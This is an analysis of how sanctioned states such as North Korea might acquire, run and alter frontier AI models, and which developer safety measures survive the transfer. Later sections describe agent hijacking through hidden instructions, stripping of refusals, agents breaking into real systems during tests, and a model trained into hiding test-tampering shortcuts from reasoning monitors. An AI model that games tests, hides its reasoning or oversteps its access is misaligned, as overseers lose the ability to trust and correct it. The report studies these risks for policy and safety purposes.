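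CNAS acknowledges that nobody can measure the effect of distillation directly. Someone would have to train the same large model twice, once with the copied data and once without, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders do not have. Test scores are also inconclusive. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming and lag on abstract puzzles, which could result from distillation or from a decision to spend scarce resources on the most useful skills.

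Several writers on AI think Washington exaggerates the role of distillation. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agreed that answers from frontier models give a student model a good start in learning to reason, but denied that they were the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicted that losing access would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent companies more than large ones with plenty of their own data. An isolated state would be closer to the independents in this respect, or worse off.

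The strongest technical reason to doubt how much copying through outputs can achieve is reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of a leading model's final performance. The student model has to produce its own attempts at each problem, which takes most of the compute, and a copier cannot buy these attempts from another company's model. Lambert concluded in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation had become less important as reinforcement learning grew. He thought it helped most when a developer was entering a new field, such as advanced physics, and needed some good examples to start from.

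Lambert also reported that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Teams working in the open have struggled to benefit from the most capable models and have sometimes done better with a smaller one. The American agencies wrote that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, but Lambert thought the timing left Fable 5 little chance to influence K3. Both could be right if Moonshot collected the data too late to make much use of it.

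Distillation would help a state with few chips do the part of training that takes little compute, but not the part that takes a lot. It saves some compute because the teacher model's owner pays for the chips that produce the answers. Lambert observed that getting access to a forbidden API was much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of GPUs. But the state would still need a reasonably good model to start from and enough chips for reinforcement learning.

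A rogue state might not need the closed-model APIs it is barred from using. The American accusations concern copying from closed models, but a developer can also train on the outputs of open-weight models, and no provider can cut off a state that runs the model on its own computers. Buying outputs from an open-weight model is also cheap. DeepSeek listed its V4 Pro model at $3.48 per million output tokens, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). At that price, 20 billion tokens, as many as the Olmo 3 team used, would cost about $70,000.

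### Open-weight release

A company that releases an open-weight model gives up control of it, since anyone can download the weights and pass them on. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, stressed in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that open-weight models differ from open-source software. A company can publish its weights and keep its data and training methods private, so a recipient may get a working model without learning how to build the next one.

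The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists the benefits of open release in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Users can keep their data private, the provider cannot change or withdraw a model they depend on, and researchers can study the model closely. The same properties would suit a secret government project. The developer could not see what the project was doing or shut off its copy of the model, and might never learn that the project had one. Some releases come with licenses that restrict use, but a state that ignores international rules is unlikely to obey a software license.

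Once a company has openly released a suitable model, the chance that a determined state can get it is close to 100%. The first step in the rogue-state scenario then depends on how capable that model is.

The best open models can already do some damage. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported an experiment with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai. Firefox's developers sometimes publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 apiece. Each attack needed only one click from the victim.

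Z.ai had delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Such a delay gives defenders time, but when it ends, careful and careless users get access together.

### How far behind the open models are

Three organizations have measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, and they disagree by a factor of two.

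| Measurement | Models and subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, many subjects | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's four-month figure comes from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

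The estimated lag depends heavily on how "not significantly better" is defined. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores and recalculated the index, and it counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of these trials. If the open model had to score higher outright, the average lag would be six months.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, illustrates the problem. It scored 151.6, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5, which was then eight months old, and 153.5 for Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months old. The margins of error on all three scores were larger than the differences between them.

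CAISI used a method from school examinations, treating each model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ. A model's chance of success depends only on θ − δ, and is 50% when the two are equal. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties together from the models' results, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

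It then put ability on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek's model had an even chance.

V4 Pro roughly matched two-month-old American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but on CAISI's it matched GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some that developers could not have seen. V4 Pro scored 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems, against 100% for GPT-5.5. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in other programming languages, it scored 44%, against GPT-5.5's 78%. Developers can tune their models to do well on public tests, so unpublished tests probably better indicate how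 a model would handle unfamiliar work.

AISI tested only cybersecurity. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran models in a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. The lag behind closed models had shrunk since 2025, when AISI measured it at 6 to 10 months.

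The estimated lag also depends on which model the testers evaluate. CAISI later found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and similar in cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Measured between release dates, the lag is about six months overall and four months in cybersecurity. The cybersecurity figure agrees with AISI's result on short tasks, so much of the apparent disagreement disappears when the testers evaluate the same model on the same subject.

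A model that is only months behind can also be much less capable. When the American and British institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, it failed to run code of its own choosing on a target, the most serious outcome, in any of 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 tasks on average, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi guessed that the model was about six months behind overall and remarked that models now progress more each month than they used to. The gap in ability could therefore widen even if the lag stays at six months.

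All these lags are measured from the day a closed model became public. If a company holds a finished model for three months before releasing it, an open model that matches it four months after release is seven months behind the company. Some models never become public, for safety or commercial reasons, and Epoch AI's index includes only models with enough public test results. Epoch AI also found that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones. It expects both factors to make its estimate of the lag too short.

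A state might still use a spy to copy a developer's best unreleased model, because relying on downloads of released models would always leave it some months behind.

### The access effect and the performance effect

A state could also wait until it could afford to train such a model itself. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models how falling training costs make this possible. Chips do more computation per dollar each year, and better algorithms need less computation to get the same result. Training a program to recognize images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

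In Pilz and colleagues' model, falling costs have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of ability requires less spending, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of spending buys more ability, so the leaders also advance. If some dangerous ability exists, the leaders will probably discover it first, then second-tier companies will reach it, and eventually small groups will. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leaders could use the time before others catch up to build defenses.

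This works less well where attack is easier than defense, as it may be in biotechnology. It also offers limited protection against loss of control, which may depend on a system's absolute capability. If operators without proper safeguards lose control of systems above a certain capability level, a state that reaches that level five years after everyone else could still lose control of its own.

### How long a state with few chips would wait

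The access effect implies a simple formula. Suppose that a leader trains a model with an amount of compute C₁, and that the compute needed for the same ability halves every h months. After t months, it has fallen to C₁ × 2^(−t/h). A follower whose compute stays at C₂ can match the original model when the requirement falls to C₂, which gives

t = h × log₂(C₁/C₂).

If compute needs halve every eight months, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute waits about 53 months, because a hundredfold reduction takes about 6.64 halvings. Newer estimates of the halving time are shorter. Barnett's range for yearly algorithmic progress implies a halving time of about 7.6 months at the low end and 2.0 months at the high end.

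| Follower's share of the leader's compute | Needs halve every 8 months | Threefold improvement a year | Sixtyfold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 27 months | 25 months | 7 months |
| One hundredth | 53 months | 50 months | 13 months |
| One thousandth | 80 months | 75 months | 20 months |

The waits in the table apply to a follower whose stock of compute never grows. A follower with a fixed budget in dollars would also benefit from cheaper chips. Pilz and colleagues estimate that chips improve by a factor of two every two years, which would shorten an eight-month halving time to six months and the 53-month wait to 40. A state that cannot buy new chips because of sanctions would not get this reduction.

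The lags that testers have measured are much shorter than the formula predicts. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used about eight times as much compute to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet as DeepSeek used for the May 2025 version of R1. If compute needs halve every eight months, DeepSeek should have needed about two years to catch up. It took three months, and the two models' scores were almost identical. Even if compute needs fell sixtyfold each year, catching up should have taken about six months.

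Followers do not have to discover everything themselves. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that many of the most notable innovations, including reasoning models, came from companies with the most compute. Followers can read the published research, hire people who know the methods, and skip experiments that others have already shown to fail. They can also distill, which means training their own models on the outputs of others. American agencies list Claude 3.7 among the models that DeepSeek copied from. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that their basic model leaves out such routes, as well as espionage and the release of weights.

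The measurements also make the followers look slightly closer to the leader than they are, because the lag is measured from the release of the leader's model and many of the tests are public. Compute is a crude measure of effort, since two companies can get quite different results from the same amount, and the leader may have used its compute inefficiently.

An isolated state might not match DeepSeek's three months, because DeepSeek had skilled researchers, a large stock of chips and a home industry to learn from. But such a state could download whatever DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai publishes. If it had enough chips, it could then run a model perhaps four to eight months behind the best public ones, whatever its own abilities.

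That depends on the companies continuing to publish. If they stopped, the state would keep every model it had already downloaded, but it would have to train any better one itself. With a hundredth of a leader's compute and little outside help, it would again have to wait years, unless the models it already had could do some of the research.

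## What a sanctioned state could build with the material

A state that had copied a frontier model could run it, fine-tune it, train a stronger successor, or use many copies of it for AI research. The hardware for these tasks ranges from two servers to a large data center.

### From two servers to a data center

Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits (half a byte) each. A standard server holds eight Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,128 gigabytes in total. The model therefore needs two servers, which leaves about 850 gigabytes for the text it is working on.

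At roughly $40,000 per chip, including a share of the server and network, the two servers would cost about $640,000. A smuggler would charge more. The servers and their cooling would draw about 24 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building could supply.

The same pair of servers, or a few more, could do a light form of fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on that changes the model's behavior. Adjusting every weight takes far more memory, because training software typically keeps about 16 bytes for each one. For Kimi K3 that comes to 45 terabytes, the memory of about 320 H200s.

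Training a new model is much harder. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on chips roughly as fast as the H200. Sixteen chips would need 20 years for that, and V3 was cheap to train, and newer models have long since overtaken it. A cluster of 100,000 chips, Barnett's upper figure for frontier training, does as much computation in an hour as 16 chips do in eight and a half months.

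Running many copies falls somewhere in between. A thousand separately loaded copies of Kimi K3 would fill 16,000 chips, but each loaded copy can work on many tasks at once. If each could handle 50 tasks, with about 17 gigabytes of spare memory per task, 200 copies on 3,200 chips would be enough for 10,000 AI workers.

| Task | Chips | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run one copy | 16 | 24 kW | $0.6 million |
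| Fine-tune a small add-on | 16 to 64 | Up to 100 kW | Up to $2.6 million |
| Fine-tune every weight | At least 320 | 0.5 MW | $13 million |
| Run 10,000 AI workers | 3,200 | 5 MW | $130 million |
| Train a new frontier model | 10,000 to 100,000 | 15 to 150 MW | $0.4 billion to $4 billion |

These are rough estimates for a model of this size, and they leave out buildings, failed experiments and salaries. A few competent engineers could run an open model with public software. DeepSeek credited about 200 people for V3.

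### North Korea's AI research

North Korea has skilled hackers and very few modern chips. Its early AI projects were meant to automate farms and factories, according to 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains*. It has since experimented with autonomous weapons, including suicide drones, and set up an AI unit called Research Center 227 under its military intelligence agency. The unit reportedly opened in March 2025 with about 90 specialists. The pseudonymous analyst cyberwarrior76 (2026) cautions in *The Offline Turn* that this account rests mainly on one security firm, DTEX, and one news outlet, Daily NK.

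South Korea's intelligence service saw signs in 2024 that North Korea was trying to develop its own generative AI, according to NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI* (2024). A programmer who graduated from Kim Chaek University of Technology in Pyongyang before defecting thought the country had enough talent. Students from Kim Chaek and Kim Il-sung universities had taken the top four places in an international hacking competition the year before. The programmer expected the country to have trouble with hardware, internet access and contact with foreign researchers.

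Researchers at the Institute for National Security Strategy in Seoul examined recent papers from North Korean universities and concluded that the country probably has working systems for face recognition, speech synthesis, voice analysis and visual tracking. Most of the hardware dates from 2016 to 2018 or consists of smuggled second-hand chips, according to a summary from the Human Rights Foundation. Such systems can be thousands of times smaller than a frontier language model, so they are weak evidence that North Korea could train one.

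A sanctioned state might still be able to run a large model on old chips. The best data-center chips of 2018 had 32 gigabytes of memory, so 44 of them could barely hold Kimi K3's weights, and a few more would provide working memory. The model would run slowly, which matters less for a few important tasks than for a large AI workforce.

The government also has people learn from foreign organizations, at least remotely. 38 North describes a North Korean IT worker who used a language model to answer questions in an interview with an AI-focused organization. About 20 other companies offering AI development jobs expressed interest in the same worker that day. The account comes from one investigator's unpublished notes. If it is typical, North Korea could be getting on-the-job AI training and some secrets from the companies it deceives.

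### Kimsuky's private language models

The most direct evidence that North Korea runs language models itself comes from Genians, a South Korean security firm. In August 2026, Genians reported on Kimsuky, a hacking group that works for North Korean military intelligence. The firm's analysts had spent months studying logs from a server the group used to control its attacks.

The logs contained traces of Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, three programs for running language models on one's own computer. They included key files that Ollama creates only when someone first launches it, so the hackers had run the program. A GPT4All database indicated that the hackers had tried to connect that program to their own collection of documents. They had also gathered speech-to-text software and components for building AI agents.

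Genians reconstructed a request, typed in Korean with North Korean spellings, to search some material for cryptocurrency wallet details and Gmail passwords. The analysts could not confirm that anyone had submitted it to an AI model. They found no large training datasets or fine-tuned models, and judged that the group was still learning how to add existing AI to its attacks. Its study materials included Korean blog posts for programmers.

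The finding comes from one company, which sells security software, and cyberwarrior76 treats it as credible but uncorroborated. Even if it is entirely correct, the logs do not show that Kimsuky could run a model as large as Kimi K3, because these programs can run small models on an ordinary PC. The logs do suggest that the group can use models without sending its prompts to an American company.

North Korean hackers have also kept using other people's AI. *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) describes a November 2026 report from Google that a suspected North Korean group had abused AI coding assistants to spread malware. The group targeted cryptocurrency organizations in North America and Europe.

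### Stolen money and smuggled chips

North Korea stole $2.8 billion from cryptocurrency companies between January 2024 and September 2025, according to a multinational sanctions monitoring team that Recorded Future's *Lazarus Doesn't Need AGI* cites. It stole more than $2 billion in 2025 alone, most of it from Bybit. At $40,000 each, $2 billion would buy 50,000 chips.

North Korea would have only part of this sum to spend on AI. The monitoring team linked the thefts to the country's weapons and missile programs, and governments sometimes recover the money. *US moves to disrupt North Korean crypto theft* (Reddy, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Justice Department obtained a court's permission to seize more than $1.2 billion stolen from the exchange Binance. But two servers would cost about 0.03% of what North Korea stole in 2025, so the price would not stop it from running a copied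 model.

Getting enough chips into the country is harder. The best evidence about large-scale smuggling concerns China. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China, or about a million chips at 1.5 kilowatts each. Haslam (2026) reported in *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China* that racks of a newer generation of banned chips turned up in a Chinese data center, which suggests that smugglers can move bulky equipment too.

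If a million chips have reached China, someone could divert 16 into North Korea without anyone noticing a shortage. Diverting 10,000 would take 1% of the total, and Chinese companies would be bidding for the same chips. The buyer would also have to house, power and repair them. At full load, the 100,000-chip cluster in the table would use about 5% of North Korea's electricity, which South Korean estimates put at roughly 25 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

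### Renting chips abroad

A state that cannot import chips could rent them over the internet from a data center in another country. For years, American export controls did not prevent this, because the Commerce Department had decided in 2009 that they did not cover cloud computing, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Separate sanctions already barred American companies from serving North Korea or Iran, but many data centers with American chips belong to foreign companies.

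*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to make it harder for certain foreign companies to train advanced models on rented American chips. It covers companies whose headquarters or parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world now needs a license if they know the data center will provide significant computing power to such a company.

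Data centers that already had such customers must get a license by February 17, 2027, to keep serving them. The agency also began requiring licenses for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it thinks diversion is especially likely. It exempted shipments to American-owned companies that meet reporting rules.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s.

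Two servers running Kimi K3 would reach 2% of the threshold. A customer just below the threshold could fine-tune every weight of the model, or run more than 2,000 AI workers under the assumptions above. Repeating DeepSeek's final training run for V3 would take that customer about five months. The rule therefore limits training a frontier model much more than using or altering a copied one.

Networked data centers that share work count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a large order among its own buildings. But a customer could apparently rent from several unconnected companies and stay below the limit at each. Training one model across such sites would be difficult. Running separate copies of a finished model across them would be easier, because the copies would have little need to communicate.

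The license requirement also depends on what the supplier knows. Companies must investigate their customers, including indirect owners, but North Korea has years of practice with false identities and front companies. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register has a similar weakness. It requires companies seeking certain chip licenses to list their remote users located in eight places, including Iran, North Korea and Russia, but a user with a convincing false identity would not be on the list.

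The November rule does not affect chips already inside North Korea or restrict AI models. It also deleted an export classification for AI model weights, which came from a Biden-era rule that the government never enforced.

### Iran and Russia

Russia is better placed than North Korea to train its own models because it has large technology companies and experienced AI researchers. Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, released a model with 702 billion parameters in November 2025 and said it had trained it from scratch. Yandex, Russia's largest search company, instead built YandexGPT 5 Pro starting from the weights of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model. Sanctions have not stopped either approach, though neither company has matched the leading American models.

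Iran has strong universities but less industry. In March 2025 it presented a prototype national AI platform, based on open-source software, that it said would keep working if the country lost its internet connection. Repeated power shortages would make a large training cluster hard to run, but two servers would be manageable, as they would in North Korea.

These countries could also help each other. NK Insider reported that a June 2024 treaty between Russia and North Korea promises cooperation in science and technology, including AI. If Russia let North Korean researchers use its data centers, North Korea's own shortage of chips would matter less. The treaty is not evidence that Russia has done so.

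### Putting the copies to work on AI research

A sanctioned state could build more if the model it copied could do AI research, because the model could replace much of the scarce human talent. Clymer and colleagues describe two speculative ways such a model might lead to rapid improvement. AI agents could find better algorithms, which would make them better at finding still more. Or a model could write its own training data, learn from it, and then write better data.

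An isolated state would still need chips for experiments. Suppose L is a project's research labor and C is its compute for experiments, each as a fraction of the leading developer's. If labor can partly make up for missing compute, the project's speed relative to the leader might be

√(L × C).

If it mostly can't, a better formula might be

2 / (1/L + 1/C).

With as much labor as the leader and 1% of its compute, the project would move at 10% of the leader's speed under the first formula and 2% under the second. Ten times as much labor would raise the first figure to 32% and leave the second at 2%. These are toy models, and nobody has settled which is more accurate.

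Running the AI researchers would also take chips. Suppose a state has 1,000 H200s, 1% of a 100,000-chip cluster, and uses half of them to run the researchers. At 50 researchers per loaded copy of the model, it could run about 1,550 researchers, each with a third of a chip for experiments. The leading developer could run the same model on 100 times as many chips. The state would therefore have about 1% of the leader's research labor and 1% of its chips for experiments, and both formulas give it 1% of the leader's speed.

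Slow progress could still speed up, because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers and more experiments. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 24 months and doubles the project's research capacity. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 13.5. If each needs three times as much, they take 36 and 54 months. In this simple model, the number of chips determines how long the first doubling takes but not whether progress then speeds up or slows down.

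A small project could therefore achieve runaway improvement in principle, but it would start late and probably run into difficulties that the theoretical model leaves out. Some ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and a state with 1,000 chips could not run the large experiments needed to find out which. It could more easily improve the tools around an existing AI model, lower the cost of running it, or train it for a narrow task such as hacking, since none of these requires a new frontier model.

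### Why a thief might be unable to improve the model

The record so far supports the skeptics. 38 North describes North Korean operators as opportunists who adapt open-source projects with minimal changes and take the easiest path rather than do original development. That approach has worked well in cybercrime, where old tools still work against careless victims, but it is poor preparation for improving a frontier model, which requires discovering things nobody has published. Kimsuky's study materials also support this view, although a hacking group may not represent the country's best AI researchers.

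A thief might struggle even to run a closed model. Weights stolen from a company's server may not come with the program that uses them, so the thief may have to rebuild it, whereas public software and instructions are available for an open model such as Kimi K3. Skilled engineers could probably do this, perhaps with an open model's help. They would then have to improve the system without its training data, the developer's records of failed experiments, or anyone who had worked on it. Bad fine-tuning can also damage abilities the thief wanted to keep, and a team without good tests might not notice.

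The Chinese companies strengthen the skeptics' case. They have thousands of chips, large teams and generous access to American models' outputs, yet they still trail the leading developers by months. An isolated state with a small fraction of those resources is very unlikely to overtake everyone, even if it starts from a stolen frontier model. It may not want to try. Recorded Future argues that North Korea only needs to make its existing hacking operations 20 to 30% more productive, which it could do by using a copied model unmodified.

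However, North Korea has surprised outsiders before, including with its uranium plant, when its leaders gave a program enough people and time. Each new generation of AI models may also make up for more of the missing expertise. Neither point resolves the shortage of chips, so training a successor remains the least likely of the four tasks. Running a copied model and making limited changes to it are well within reach. The most likely dangerous system from such a project is therefore an altered copy of someone else's model that keeps most of the original's abilities.

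## Which safety measures are lost in the transfer

The danger of an altered copy would depend partly on which of the original developer's precautions come with it. Measures built into the model transfer with the weights, but a state that takes the model must rebuild the operational measures or go without them.

### What developers do in 2026

Alignment training, the main built-in safety measure, is meant to give a model the behavior its developer wants, such as telling the truth, staying within its instructions and refusing dangerous requests. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists model training first and then several operational measures. Google applies safeguards while the model answers users, watches for abuse after launch, acts against offending accounts and runs a separate program for trusted users. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) similarly distinguishes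 between model-level and system-level safeguards. The system-level ones include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous material.

Google also tests its models for dangerous abilities, brings in outside testers, and checks whether a model cheats at its tasks or oversteps its instructions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes an additional review before the company uses a model internally, since a model can do damage there before any customer has access to it. Automated monitors then scan records of what the company's AI agents have done, including in training runs and tests. Anthropic also blocks some actions as they happen, runs agents in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), and reviews proposed code changes.

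These records let a developer search for problems it missed. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real external systems during cybersecurity tests, because a configuration error had connected a supposedly closed test to the internet. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents and missed a fourth. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An initial pass selected 9.2 million of these, which Claude reviewed more closely. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A secret project could do something similar only if it had kept its records and had enough spare chips to analyze them.

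Outside reviewers provide another check. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes its pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR (2026) also examined Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research before Anthropic released the model. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire, let METR interview an employee and gave METR access to the model for ten business days. METR called its assessment preliminary, and Anthropic could edit the summary. Even this limited review required letting outsiders in, which a secret state project could hardly do.

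Developers can also slow development or hold a model back. After one of its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI said on August 18, 2026, that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. OpenAI also delayed a release, citing a safety review (X-Risk Daily, *X-Risk Weekly*, 2026).

All of these precautions are imperfect. Anthropic overlooked a gap in one of its classifiers for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. A fair comparison would therefore set a copy with few precautions against an original whose precautions have gaps.

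### What each route carries over

A state that steals a model's weights to build a hacking tool has an obvious reason to remove the model's refusals, and AISI describes these as often easy to reverse. Careless fine-tuning could also damage the model's honesty and its tendency to follow instructions, even though the state has no such reason to remove them.

The thief might also take a version that the developer saved before finishing its safety training, which would lack some of the built-in measures. A company that relies on classifiers to catch dangerous requests may have left weaknesses in the model itself. These would matter little on the company's own servers, where the classifiers are running, but would matter a great deal if someone ran the model without them.

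The developer's test results can still be valid after the transfer. If Google has published evidence that a model does not sabotage its operators, that evidence still applies to an exact copy used in a similar way. It becomes less reliable once the state retrains the model or gives it tools and tasks that Google never tested. The state would then need its own tests and people who can interpret them.

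Open release transfers much the same things as theft does. The main difference is that a developer planning to publish weights knows it cannot recall them, so it can strengthen the built-in measures and publish its test results before release. AISI thinks combining such steps could meaningfully reduce the risk, but that no current approach guarantees safety.

Distillation probably carries over the fewest safety measures. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) warns that distilled models keep strong coding abilities but learn "little, if any" of the original model's safety training. The forum is an industry body whose members want to stop unauthorized distillation, and the brief gives no measurements. Its claim is still plausible, because copiers mostly ask the original model about the skills they want, such as programming, so few of the answers will show it refusing to help with a weapon.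 Copiers can also discard any refusals they get.

A distilled model can still have safeguards if its new developer adds them. American agencies accuse Z.ai of distilling American models, yet CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking. GLM-5.2 may have learned to refuse from another company's model, or Z.ai may have trained it to do so separately.

Stolen know-how can include safety methods. A training recipe may contain a stage that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, which the thief can follow or skip. Some methods are harder to leave out because they also make the model useful. For instance, training on people's judgments of answers can teach a model both to be helpful and to avoid harm. But a state that wanted only the helpfulness could use the same method with different judgments.

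| Route | Arrives intact | Arrives but can be removed | Does not arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Published test results, valid until the model changes | Refusals and other trained behavior | Classifiers, monitoring, outside review, the developer's power to withdraw the model |
| Open release | Published test results and safety advice | Refusals and other trained behavior | Monitoring, outside review, the developer's power to withdraw the model |
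| Distillation | Little or nothing | Any cautious habits that the student picked up | Most alignment training and all operational measures |
| Stolen know-how | Safety lessons, if the stolen material includes them | Safety stages in the training recipe | A trained model and the staff and systems that supervised it |

A thief with deep access to a company's systems might also steal its classifiers and monitoring software, but the state would still need people to run those programs, investigate their warnings and stop the model when necessary. The state could switch the model off, since the copy would be on its own servers, but this would help only if someone noticed a problem in time and was willing to act on it.

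### Tests of open-weight models' safeguards

Government testers have found that the safeguards on recent open-weight models do little to prevent their use for hacking. AISI reported that its 2026 evaluations of such models were "largely unimpeded" by safeguards. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a short task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program works), but the refusals did not prevent AISI from testing it.

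In CAISI's tests, whether GLM-5.2 refused depended on how the testers framed the request. The model refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorized purpose, and it was fairly resistant to publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. But it never refused in ten tasks that required it to write working attacks on software over as many as 300 turns. Legitimate security researchers also do this kind of work, so a model that judges requests by their stated purpose may not refuse it.

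The same pattern appeared in biology, but it was weaker. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI tested the American models with their public safeguards on, including classifiers, so it was comparing whole systems. A thief who took only an American model's weights would not get the classifiers, so the results might be different for a stolen model.

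*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks or carry out offensive operations. In the same simulated company network that UK AISI had used to test GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate path for an attacker, so real targets would usually be harder. The testers got this result without removing any of the model's built-in safeguards. CAISI also left GLM-5.2's safeguards in place when testing it, and describes those results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

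These findings are evidence about misuse. A model that writes an attack when its operator asks for one is under that operator's control, and in a narrow sense it is more obedient than a model that refuses. The tests therefore provide little evidence about whether a state would lose control of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. To find that out, testers would have to check whether the models deceive their operators, ignore the limits operators set or resist correction, which a model could do even if it refused every dangerous question.

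CAISI also tested resistance to agent hijacking, a built-in measure that has more to do with control. In this kind of attack, an outsider hides instructions in an email or document, and an AI agent that reads them carries them out against its operator's wishes. None of the 31 public attacks that CAISI tried succeeded against GLM-5.2. When an automated system searched for new attacks, the model appeared to resist longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. A state would want to keep this protection because its enemies could otherwise hijack its agents.

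### Precautions that exist only as knowledge

Some precautions are lessons developers have learned about how training can go wrong, rather than part of the weights or a monitoring system. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives an example from Google. Google was penalizing a model for appearing to complete tasks without properly doing them, and accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. Developers read this kind of reasoning for signs of bad behavior.

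After the change, the model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that could catch only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would then have missed more than a third of all shortcuts.

Training strengthens whatever behavior avoids the penalty. If a model is penalized for writing "I will change the test so that my code passes," it can fix the code instead, or it can change the test and leave out the sentence. Both avoid the penalty, and the second may take less effort.

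Google's rule is not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. A state that copied the weights would not receive this rule, and its engineers might do the opposite, because punishing alarming reasoning seems like common sense. They would then see fewer alarming statements and could conclude that the model had become safer, when they had partly trained it to hide what it was doing.

They could discover the mistake by checking the model's actions independently of its reasoning, but they would need to suspect a problem first. One such check would be to give the model programming tasks with faulty tests and see whether it altered the test files.

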